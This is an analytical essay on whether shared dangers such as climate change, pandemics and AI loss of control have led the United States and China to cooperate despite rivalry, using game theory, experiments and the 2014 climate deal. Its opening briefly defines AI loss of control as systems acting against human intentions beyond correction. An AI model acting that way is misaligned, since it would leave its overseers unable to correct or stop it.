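# Whether shared catastrophic threats have overcome US–China rivalry: climate, pandemics and AI

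## What is claimed, and what would count as rivalry being overcome?

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies, defence budgets and research efforts. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto on the UN Security Council. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both described the relationship as "strategic competition". The phrase means a rivalry in which each state treats the other's gains in power, wealth or technology as a loss to itself.

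The two countries also face shared catastrophic threats, which are dangers that could severely harm both and that neither can remove alone. Climate change and pandemics are the familiar examples. Many people now add loss of control of artificial intelligence, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

Governments have had institutions for dealing with climate and disease for decades. Under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, nearly every country meets yearly to negotiate over greenhouse gases. Those negotiations produced the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own emissions target. The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, coordinates the response to epidemics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) tracks and fights disease for the American government and lends experts abroad.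 Its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), dates from 2002.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that fear of a common disaster overrides strategic competition, so that states cooperate even when they must give up some competitive advantage, or keep cooperating when the rivalry intensifies. The columnist Thomas Friedman predicted in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (*The New York Times*, 2025) that AI will force the two countries to compete fiercely and at the same time to "cooperate at a depth our two countries have never attempted before".

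So even the strong claim requires the rivals only to give something up, not to end their rivalry. Friedman and the former Microsoft research chief Craig Mundie propose that every AI-enabled system the two countries build should contain a "trust adjudicator", which would check each action against national laws and widely shared moral principles before the system could carry it out. Three working groups, modelled on US–Soviet arms control, would negotiate the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Friedman concedes that neither government is eager to accept limits that might slow its AI industry, and that the scheme may prove impossible. His column is therefore partly a forecast and partly a plea. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, comes closer to a plea. MIT Sloan reported him as saying that everyone is "in the same boat" on an AI takeover, so everyone "ought to be able to cooperate".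 Historical evidence can be used to test the forecast, but it is of little use in judging what countries ought to do.

Friedman widened the argument in May 2026, in a column that the Oman Observer reprinted as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026). He compares the present with 1972, when Richard Nixon met Mao Zedong and a common Soviet enemy brought the two countries together. In place of the Soviet Union, he lists dangers too large for any one state, including climate change, pandemics and AI. Friedman also concedes that the world has postponed many of these problems or got by with limited collaboration on them. If so, the older threats have not yet produced the cooperation he expects AI to bring about.

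The weak form of the claim is that a common danger allows limited joint work while the competition continues. Thomas Greminger, a diplomat who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues for something close to this in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), though the headline is bolder than his argument. He thinks that seeing the same danger "may be sufficient to bring even strategic rivals to the table", and wants a light framework of common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards, and some way of responding together. He cites the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as precedents.

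A joint project of two Washington research institutes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Brookings, is based on a more pessimistic version of the weak claim. CSIS's *Advancing Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition* starts from the judgement that large-scale cooperation on climate, food and health looks "increasingly remote". The project's researchers therefore study past cases, such as smallpox and Ebola, for ways to keep smaller joint efforts going.

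The weak claim is much easier to satisfy, because one meeting is enough to get rivals "to the table". A joint laboratory project that both sides welcome when relations are good would support Greminger's claim but would do little to support Friedman's forecast, so the kind of cooperation in each case matters.

### Five levels of cooperation

In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which governments pursuing their own interests happen to help others. Governments cooperate only when they adjust their behaviour to what others want or are likely to want. Cooperation therefore presupposes actual or potential conflict, since without conflict they would have nothing to adjust. It need not involve a treaty or even bargaining, because one government may quietly shift its policy to avoid harming another.

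Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) offer a way to measure the adjustment in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They define the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states away from the course they would otherwise have taken. Combining those two ideas with the question of who gains on whom gives five levels. The table illustrates them with an invented example in which two rival countries that depend on wheat exports face a new fungus that could wipe out both harvests.

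| Level | What the two governments do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing together | Each finds the fungus in its fields and keeps quiet about it |
| Talk | They meet and make statements, and neither changes its conduct | The farm ministers meet every spring and declare the fungus a common danger |
| Parallel action | Each does what it would have done anyway | Both announce on the same day that they will spray their fields, which each had already budgeted for to save its own crop |
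| Coordinated action | Each accepts real costs because the other does too | Both burn a belt of healthy wheat along the border, which neither would have done alone |
| Cooperation that overrides rivalry | At least one gives up a competitive advantage, or the coordinated action lasts when relations worsen | One hands over the resistant seed with which it was about to take the other's customers; or the burning goes on after a border clash has emptied both embassies |

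Only the last level counts as overriding rivalry. Burning the wheat is expensive, but it counts only as coordinated action because both countries lose about the same amount and neither gets ahead. Giving away the seed reaches the top level because it changes which country wins. Cooperation can also reach that level by persisting, but only if the part that lasts is joint action that requires sacrifice. A yearly meeting that survives a crisis does not qualify.

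The hardest distinction to make in practice is between parallel and coordinated action, because nobody can observe what a government would have done otherwise. As a substitute, Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions when the agreement was signed or the trend in the years before, though they admit that both are crude. If a country's pollution was about to fall for economic reasons that the earlier trend did not yet show, analysts using either baseline would attribute the fall to the agreement, even though it would have happened anyway.

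A similar scale appears in a codebook that the Oslo/Seattle Project (1996) drew up for comparing international regimes. It grades the "level of collaboration" from 0, joint deliberation with no joint action, to 5, fully integrated planning and implementation with a central appraisal of results. The scale measures how closely members integrate their work, so a fully integrated programme would score 5 even if its members gave up nothing for it. The project scored change in behaviour separately, against the hypothetical situation without the regime. That second score is more useful for judging rivalry, though it also leaves out whether a government lost ground to its competitor.

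### Why a joint statement proves little

Governments choose what to promise, and because they are often unsure how burdensome a commitment will be, they enter agreements cautiously. Raustiala (2010) observes in *Information and International Agreements* that they often negotiate treaties that essentially formalize the status quo. Such "shallow" agreements are attractive because hardly anyone breaks them.

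A government may keep its promises because they were easy, so even a perfect record of compliance means little until someone checks how hard the promises were to keep. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favours budget cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. More likely, her orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

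They also give a reason to expect countries to promise only what is easy when nothing enforces the promise. In their worked example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent, and each is tempted to cheat on any deal to lower them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefit. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even if retaliation never ends, a treaty that cuts tariffs by more than about 37 percent cannot hold. These figures come from one model of trade and would not apply to agreements on pandemics or climate. But a joint statement normally carries no penalty for breaking it, so by the same reasoning it would usually commit its signatories to little that either would later want to get out of.

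In July 2014 the US and China held their annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Glaser (2014), in *Still Treading Water, the Sixth S&ED*, counted 116 "outcomes" on the strategic side and more than 90 points of agreement on the economic side. One was a promise to intensify talks on an investment treaty, which the two governments had now agreed to keep discussing for six years in a row. Glaser judged that none of the main problems in the relationship had been solved.

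Purchases can similarly be parallel action presented as a concession. China has offered to buy American aircraft, beef and soybeans in return for trade concessions, but the Congressional Research Service notes that China typically buys these goods and had held back purchases during the talks. The two sides also don't always publish the same version of a promise. When the leaders committed to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" in May 2026, a White House fact sheet added the words "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", which the Chinese accounts of the meeting left out. By September, progress on the trade commitments from May was uneven, according to ABC News' *Fulfilling earlier US-China agreements is a work in progress* (2026).

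Statements can still be useful, because a promise with a date gives outsiders something to check and may change what each side expects of the other. But the evidence about rivalry lies in what the governments did afterwards, what they gave up to do it, and whether they kept doing it after they quarrelled.

### How hostile relations were, 2014 to 2026

That last test depends on knowing when they quarrelled.

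In 2014 relations were tense, but most channels were still open. On 19 May American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking five companies and a trade union to steal secrets useful to Chinese competitors. The attorney general called these the first charges against a state actor for this type of hacking (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*). China denied the accusations and suspended a joint working group on cyber security. In the South China Sea, where China and its neighbours have competing claims, China placed an oil rig in waters that Vietnam disputes. It also began building up land at seven sites in the Spratly Islands, some with airstrips long enough for any aircraft in its air force (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2015). In August a Chinese fighter came within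 30 feet of an American patrol plane (Burns, 2014, *Pentagon cites 'dangerous' Chinese jet intercept*).

Yet that same summer the two countries launched eight joint demonstration projects on carbon capture and smart electricity grids. Glaser also records that China joined an American-led naval exercise for the first time, sending four ships. It sent a fifth, uninvited, to spy on the exercise. China retaliated over the hacking charges by targeting cyber talks and American technology firms, but left the two countries' other scheduled activities mostly alone. Cooperation from 2014 therefore passed a milder test than it would have faced a few years later.

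The trade war began in 2018, when the first Trump administration put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods and China answered with its own. A partial deal in January 2020 brought a pause, but relations soon worsened with the pandemic. That July the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, and China shut the American consulate in Chengdu. The Biden administration kept most of the tariffs.

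In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China responded by holding large live-fire exercises around the island and cancelling or suspending eight channels of contact with Washington, including climate talks. This is about as clean a test of whether cooperation persists as the period offers, because relations worsened suddenly and over something unrelated to any shared threat.

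In 2025, soon after returning to office, President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. By April each side had pushed its rates past 100 percent, and China had begun restricting exports of some rare earths, metals that many industries need. Negotiators agreed a 90-day truce in Geneva in May, but within three weeks each government was accusing the other of bad faith, according to a chronology in Marianas Variety's *Trump's trade war with China in focus ahead of May summit*. The truce survived, and after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October, both sides paused some of their measures until November 2026. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* says trade talks had become "the arms control of the 21st century". The comparison fits because both governments backed off over the damage each could do to the other, not because of any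 danger from outside.

Relations were warmer in 2026, at least between the leaders. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* that the September visit produced personal diplomacy but no big public breakthroughs. In Shenzhen the two agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

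Washington's vocabulary has changed too. The second Trump administration speaks of a "balance of power" and a "stable peace" where its predecessors spoke of strategic competition. It is doubtful that the competition itself has eased. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls went unresolved in Shenzhen. The next day, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American curbs on those chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente. Whatever the two governments agreed in 2026, they agreed during a thaw, and those agreements have not yet faced a crisis like the one in August 2022.

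## When should fear of a common disaster make rivals cooperate?

A government may reject a deal that would benefit its country because the deal would benefit a rival more. Scholars of international relations argued for years over how often this happens. This matters for shared threats because removing a common danger helps both countries, but rarely by the same amount once their contributions are taken into account.

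### Who gains more

Keohane and the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in the mid-1980s that states can learn to cooperate without a world government. They reasoned from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's cheating in the next round, so keeping a bargain can be the better choice.

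Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that this reasoning assumes each state looks only at its own payoff. He wrote as a realist, and realists hold that states must see to their own survival because no higher authority enforces promises between them. He called states "defensive positionalists". They need not want to dominate anyone, but they fear falling behind, since a partner that gains more today may use the extra strength against them later. He drew on the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?" before they ask whether both will gain.

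Grieco turned the fear into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gets from a deal, W is what its partner gets, and U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for the gap between V and W. The number k measures how much the state minds that gap. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose a deal is worth 5 to one state (V) and 8 to its partner, a gap of 3. If k is 0.5, the state subtracts 1.5 from the deal's value, which leaves 3.5, and it signs. If k is 2, it subtracts 6, which leaves −1, and it refuses even though the deal would have made it richer. The state refuses whenever k is greater than V divided by the gap, here 5/3, or about 1.7.

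If both countries gain equally from a deal that removes a disaster, the gap is zero and k has no effect, so even bitter rivals should sign. That is probably the best theoretical argument for Friedman's forecast. But somebody has to pay for prevention, and unequal bills create a gap. Suppose the disaster is certain without a deal and each country would lose 100, and that preventing it costs one country 30 and the other 10. The country with the larger bill gains 70 and its rival gains 90. The first country will refuse only if its k is above 3.5, which would take an extraordinary dislike of falling behind. Now suppose both governments put the chance of disaster at 40 percent. The expected loss avoided falls to 40 each, so the net gains are 10 and 30. The gap is still 20, but the first country will now refuse if its k is above 0.5. When a disaster seems less likely, the shared benefit of preventing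 it shrinks while the difference in what each country pays stays the same.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula does not match his written claim that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partner to gain more. For a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, with k at 0.7, the formula gives the first state a value of 0.5, which is barely positive but enough to sign. The formula therefore allows a good deal of cooperation that the written claim rules out. Lieshout's other objection is more useful here: Grieco compared a state's gains with its partner's and neglected what would happen to the state if it did nothing. A state may loathe the fact that an ally will profit far more from their alliance and still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a third country. If a plague takes the place of the third country,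 this becomes the strong claim about shared threats, reached from realist premises, though it depends heavily on the destruction being certain.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that worry about one state gaining more than another stops states from cooperating when there are only two of them. The worry matters much less when there are more, because a country that gains less than its partner may still pull ahead of everyone outside the deal, and if it refuses, others may take its place. It also matters much less if the states did not face a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The United States and China are closer to a two-player contest than most pairs of countries, so Snidal's result is less reassuring about them than about, say, trade among European states.

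Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that scholars had wrongly built k, a state's concern with gaps in gains, into their assumptions about what states want. In his model, states care about their own payoffs, and a concern with gaps appears or disappears as the constraints on them change. The most important constraint is the cost of war. If that cost is low enough to make fighting a real option, a state that gains more this year can use the surplus to attack next year, so its partner has to care about the gap. If war costs too much to be worth trying, the surplus is no threat and both states can take their gains. An essay on the debate, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), sums up Powell's later work by saying that both camps had mistaken an effect for a cause.

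On this view, k depends more on a country's current circumstances than on its national character. It should rise when two countries expect to fight and fall when they do not. This makes it harder to argue that a common danger can overcome rivalry, because k will be highest when the rivalry most needs overcoming.

The 2024 essay also draws on bargaining theory to argue that anything important enough to fight over, such as territory, can be divided, and that any division gives one side more only by giving the other less. By that standard all gains are relative, and there is no use debating whether states pursue relative or absolute gains. Safety from a disaster that would hit everyone is a fairly clear exception, because one country's safety does not reduce the other's. But the cost of that safety can be divided like any other good, and so can the markets and weapons that a country might have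 to give up.

### A game with a disaster in it

The formula assumes a deal already exists. A simple game helps explain why two governments might never reach one, even though both fear the same disaster.

Two rivals each choose whether to race ahead with a dangerous activity or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, neither gains on the other, and with probability p a disaster occurs and each loses 100. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10, and the probability of the disaster, which still hits both, falls to 0.8p. The table gives the average result for three values of p.

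| Chance of disaster if both race (p) | Both hold back | Both race | Racing alone | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −5 | +6 | −14 |
| 30% | 0 | −30 | −14 | −34 |
| 60% | 0 | −60 | −38 | −58 |

A government that expects its rival to hold back can expect a payoff of 0 from holding back too and 10 − 80p from racing alone, so racing is better if p is below 12.5 percent. If it expects its rival to race, it can expect −100p from racing too and −10 − 80p from holding back alone. Racing is then better if 20p is less than 10, or p is below 50 percent.

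The two boundaries are far apart because holding back does much less good when the other side is racing. It then removes only a fifth of the danger, but the side that holds back still loses 10.

Below 12.5 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 50 percent, holding back is always better, and neither government needs a treaty, or even a good opinion of the other, to do it. In between, each prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, which game theorists call an assurance game. This game has two stable outcomes, one safe and one dangerous, and fear of the disaster alone does not determine which one the players reach.

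In the middle range, a government does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than (1 − 2p)/6p, where p is the chance of disaster. It needs to be about 78 percent confident in its rival when the chance of disaster is 15 percent, 50 percent confident when it is 20 percent, and only 22 percent confident when it is 30 percent. Greater fear can therefore replace trust up to a point, but when the danger seems modest, cooperation depends almost entirely on trust.

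Each government acts on the probability of disaster it perceives, and the two may perceive different ones. Suppose one puts it at 10 percent and the other at 40. The less worried government will race regardless. The more worried one knows this, and even at 40 percent its best reply to a rival that is certain to race is to race too. A government can therefore greatly fear a disaster and still help cause it, because it doubts that its rival is frightened enough.

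Grieco's k makes restraint harder. The gap between the two sides is 20 when one races alone, so even a moderate k of 0.5 adds 10 to the payoff from racing alone and subtracts 10 from the payoff of the side left behind. This raises the lower boundary from 12.5 percent to 25 percent and the upper one from 50 percent to 100 percent, so no chance of disaster short of certainty makes restraint safe regardless of what the rival does. With k at 2, racing is always the better choice until the chance of disaster passes 62.5 percent.

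The payoffs are invented, and changing them moves the boundaries. Doubling the harm from the disaster, for example, halves both. But the direction of each effect agrees with older and more general work. Jervis (1978) used the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation becomes likelier when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting the other side gains little, when mutual failure to cooperate is very harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A shared catastrophic threat changes only the harm from mutual failure, while the other three conditions depend on the rivalry.

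### What kind of effort a danger calls for

Countries facing a shared danger have choices other than racing or holding back. Global public goods are benefits that no country can be shut out of once they exist. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted these goods by what it takes to supply them.

Some threats can be averted by one country's effort. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one capable country could deflect it, and would have strong reason to do so even if no other country helped. Rivals might still quarrel over who controls the rockets, but they would not have to cooperate to prevent the impact.

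Other efforts succeed only if every country does its part. Smallpox was gone only when the last infected country, Somalia, was free of it in 1977, and one government that could not or would not vaccinate could have undone everyone else's work. In such cases it makes sense for a rich country to pay for a poor one's programme, and even for a country to help its rival, because a threat that persists in one country can spread to others.

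Limiting climate change depends on the total of all countries' cuts in greenhouse gases. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so each country benefits from other countries' cuts and is tempted to leave the cutting to them. No country can solve the problem alone, but because one country's refusal wouldn't completely ruin the effort, each can easily see its own cuts as dispensable.

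Under mutual restraint, countries supply the benefit by not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Restraint may cost no money, but each country gives up whatever advantage it could have gained by going ahead. The worked game above is of this type. Barrett's fifth type, coordination, covers benefits such as shared technical standards. Rivals find this type easier because once most countries have adopted a standard, the rest have their own reasons to follow.

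Barrett's scheme separates global problems by the kind of cooperation they need, although people often speak as though they all called for the same solidarity. Two rivals might manage a weakest-link problem well but fail at restraint, even if their fear of each danger and dislike of each other stay the same. One threat can also combine these types. Stopping an epidemic, for example, requires every country to report its outbreaks, but a single laboratory can invent the vaccine.

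### Paying to prevent a loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether students cooperate when they fear a common loss. They divided the students into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, after seeing what the others had paid in the round before. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing that money too. The probability of this loss was 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group, and the players knew it from the start.

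Each player's equal share of the target was €20. If everyone paid it, each went home with €20 for certain. If nobody paid anything, each went home with an average of €4 when the risk was 90 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €36 when it was 10 percent. On average, cooperating was therefore clearly better than paying nothing at 90 percent risk, no different at 50 percent and worse at 10 percent.

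Five of the ten groups that faced the 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. People do respond to the size of a risk, but half the groups failed even when everyone knew that failure would almost certainly cost them everything they had left. Many of the failures were close. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, which models the same game, calls a narrow miss the worst possible result, since the players have contributed money and still face the loss.

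Later versions of the game changed one condition at a time. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 percent game with starting sums from €20 to €60 and found that poorer players contributed more than their fair share. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports the same pattern. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that players who could signal their mood and expectations did better, even in culturally mixed groups. The signals kept willing players contributing when the fund fell behind, but did not sway committed free riders.

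In all these games, the danger disappears once contributions reach a target. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, examined other ways risk could fall as contributions rise, and concluded that how the risk falls can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible at all.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a version of that problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could propose a group target and pledge contributions before they paid. They then bought chips for a common pool, at €1 each after a cheaper first batch. Some groups knew that each player would lose €15 if the pool held fewer than 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, but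 cooperation collapsed among those that did not.

When players know that the threshold is 150 chips and the pool holds exactly that many, a player who withholds one chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of a hundred chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes the chip, which costs €1, and €1.50 to the ten players together. The group therefore gains from every extra chip, but no player has a selfish reason to contribute one. Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference when everyone knew the threshold.

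Players who faced the uncertain threshold still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than the targets required and then contributed less than they had pledged. Governments that endorse a goal and then fall short of it may be responding to the same incentives, and were not necessarily lying when they endorsed it.

*Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), by the same two researchers, tested how much certainty groups needed by narrowing the range in steps. Groups almost always crossed the threshold until the range narrowed to a certain point, after which they often stayed on the safe side. Using the payoffs above, and ignoring a small return that every chip paid to all players, each chip is worth 50 cents to its buyer when the range is thirty chips, and €1.50, which is more than it costs, when the range is ten. A modest gain in knowledge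 may therefore have no effect, while a slightly larger one may increase cooperation greatly, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that each new scientific report will bring a little more cooperation.

It is debatable how far these results apply to governments. The students were not rivals who could use one another's losses to get ahead, so Grieco's k (sensitivity to relative gains) was about zero, and the experiments did not test whether fear of a common loss outweighs fear of a competitor. The experimenters also told the students the odds, which they had no reason to doubt. Governments dispute the odds, and each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. The students risked only €40 that was not their own, and they answered to nobody. A president answers to voters, industries and generals, and may have left office before the disaster arrives. But states can inspect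 one another, write treaties, offer payments and spend years building a record of kept promises, none of which the students could do. The experiments therefore give better evidence about which conditions hinder cooperation than about how often states will cooperate.

### Eagles and Rattlers

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif built rivalry into his experiment. In the summer of 1954, he and his colleagues brought 22 boys, aged about eleven and from similar white, Protestant, middle-class homes, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The staff kept the boys in two groups that at first did not know about each other. The groups named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. Then the staff announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocketknives only for the winning side. Within days the boys were burning each other's flags and raiding each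 other's cabins.

Sherif first tried simple contact. The two groups ate and watched films together, but used the occasions to trade insults and throw food. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed. A film that everyone wanted to see cost more than either group could pay. A truck that was to fetch food would not start, and the boys hauled it with their tug-of-war rope. No single episode ended the hostility, but it faded over several days. At the end of the tournament, about 6 percent of the friends the Rattlers named, and about 8 percent of those the Eagles named, were in the other group. After the joint tasks, the figures were 36 and 23 percent, and most of the boys asked to ride home on one bus.

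Sherif called these tasks superordinate goals, meaning aims that both groups hold and that neither can reach without the other. Averting a shared catastrophe is very close to such a goal, and people who expect a common danger to unite rivals are often repeating his conclusion, knowingly or not.

Critics have considerably weakened Sherif's findings. Michael Billig, a social psychologist, pointed out in 1976 that the adults at the camp were a third group, which held all the power and set the contests, the prizes and the breakdowns. Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer reported in 1983 that English scout patrols, whose members already knew one another, competed at their annual camp without turning hostile in the way Sherif described. *The Lost Boys* (2018), by the psychologist Gina Perry, reconstructs an earlier attempt at Middle Grove in New York in 1953. The boys there had mixed before the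 staff divided them, and they would not turn on each other even when the staff secretly sabotaged their belongings. They came to suspect the adults, and Sherif abandoned the study. The Robbers Cave results therefore come from the attempt that produced the outcome the researchers badly wanted.

Even taken at face value, the study is weak evidence about great powers. The boys had been enemies for only about a week. They could see the stalled truck and knew at once whether pulling had moved it, and the staff had chosen tasks at which the boys would soon succeed. Neither side had a government with past wrongs to avenge or a technological lead to protect, and no higher authority can set such tasks for Washington and Beijing.

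The timing also matters. When the boys hauled the truck, the tournament was over and the Eagles already had their knives, so neither side risked losing a prize by helping. Sherif never tested whether they would also help if the truck broke down just before a deciding tug-of-war, when the scores were level and they needed their only rope for the contest.

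## How did the 2014 climate announcement come about?

For years the United States and China each cited the other as a reason for doing little about climate change. Members of the US Congress objected to a treaty that required less of China than of the United States, and Chinese officials found it hard to accept new obligations while the United States, then the world's biggest polluter, was not acting. Kelly Sims Gallagher, a Tufts University professor who worked on the American side of the 2014 negotiations, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that some people called this standoff a suicide pact.

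### The quarrel at Copenhagen

The 1992 climate convention divided the world into developed and developing countries, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets only for the developed ones. Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator from 2009 to 2016, calls this division a "firewall" in the Georgetown University podcast interview *Todd Stern* (2019). He objected mainly because it was permanent. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required developing countries to take on much the same duties as rich ones after a ten-year delay, whereas under Kyoto a country could grow as rich as it liked and still have no emissions target. The Senate would never have approved Kyoto, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

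Chinese negotiators reasonably replied that most of the warming came from two centuries of burning coal and oil in Europe and America, and that the average Chinese person still emitted far less than the average American.

In the last months of the Bush administration, senior Republicans and Democrats led two secret missions to China, which produced a draft climate agreement in March 2009, according to the Taipei Times (2009). Nobody signed it, though some participants hoped for an accord by that autumn.

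On the last day of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen that December, Obama wanted to see the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, but his staff had trouble finding him. They heard that Wen was in another part of the building with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, so Obama walked in unannounced and asked for a seat. They argued for most of an hour over two points. Obama wanted some international review of developing countries' reports on their own emissions, and he wanted those countries to submit their promises to the UN instead of just announcing them at home. China gave way on both after a long search for wording mild enough for it to accept. The full conference then declined to adopt the resulting accord and only "took note" of it.

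The 2009 Copenhagen summit left a good deal of bitterness, but it also led to a change of method that made the 2014 announcement possible. Gallagher recalls that governments had until then tried to negotiate one another's targets, with the United States telling China what its number should be. After Copenhagen they moved towards letting each country set its own target, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to be seen giving in to the other.

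### Nine quiet months

John Kerry became US secretary of state early in 2013 and wanted to do more with China on climate. That year the two governments set up a Climate Change Working Group, led by Stern and Xie Zhenhua, to run joint projects in areas such as cleaner vehicles and electricity grids. Xie was deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful agency that drafts China's five-year plans. He and Stern had become friends. Each took the other to his home town, and Stern took Xie to a Cubs game in Chicago.

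In June 2013 Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and agreed to work on limiting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners that trap a lot of heat. The agreement covered only one group of chemicals, but it encouraged the Americans to try something bigger.

Kerry asked Stern in January 2014 what they should do next. Someone on Stern's staff suggested that the two presidents announce their countries' new climate targets together in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. All countries were due to publish targets before the Paris climate conference at the end of 2015, so the two countries would be announcing theirs early. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States in front of its partners in the developing world.

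The journalist Jeff Goodell reconstructed the talks in *How a deal was sealed* from interviews with those involved. In February Stern sounded out Xie by telephone, and a few days later Kerry put the idea to Xi and other Chinese leaders. John Podesta, the White House counsellor who ran Obama's climate policy, said they were interested but not eager. In March Obama sent Xi a letter proposing that both countries make serious commitments for the years after 2020. The letter also dealt with North Korea and the South China Sea. The Irrawaddy reported, citing unnamed American officials, that Xi was still noncommittal when the two met in The Hague later that month.

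The Americans had little to bargain with until June, when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, a set of rules to cut power stations' carbon emissions to 30 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. This gave them a concrete policy to show Beijing. Even so, at the annual US–China dialogue in July, Chinese officials told Podesta and Stern that a deal might be possible in 2015 but not before. The two Americans wanted it sooner because an early announcement would give them more influence over the Paris negotiations. Obama sent a second letter in September, two pages long and mostly about the joint announcement.

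Xi then did not attend a UN climate summit in New York, which some outsiders took as a bad sign. But he sent Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli, who asked to see Obama and told him Xi had decided to go ahead.

The Chinese negotiators did not propose numbers until the last week of October, when they offered to stop the growth of China's carbon emissions by 2030. The Americans asked for an earlier date and learned that the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had already approved 2030. Podesta and Stern worried that critics at home would say China had obtained a licence to pollute for another 16 years while Americans paid for cuts straight away. The two men knew that China had an internal goal of getting a fifth of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and they pressed Xie's side to make it public. The Chinese hesitated and asked for wording on the duties of rich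 and poor countries that the Americans could not accept. Podesta and Stern flew home without a deal.

The two sides negotiated the trade by email and telephone over the following days and finished only on the eve of the summit. China would publish the 20 percent goal and promise to try to peak its emissions early. In return, the text would keep a distinction between the obligations of developed and developing countries. Nothing had leaked in nine months, and the announcement on 12 November astonished the press.

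### What the two presidents promised

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) states each country's commitments in a few lines. The United States "intends" to cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and to make "best efforts" to reach 28 percent. China "intends" its carbon dioxide emissions to peak "around 2030", and to make best efforts to peak earlier. It also intends to raise the non-fossil share of its primary energy to around 20 percent by 2030. Primary energy is all the energy a country uses, including fuel for cars and factories as well as electricity.

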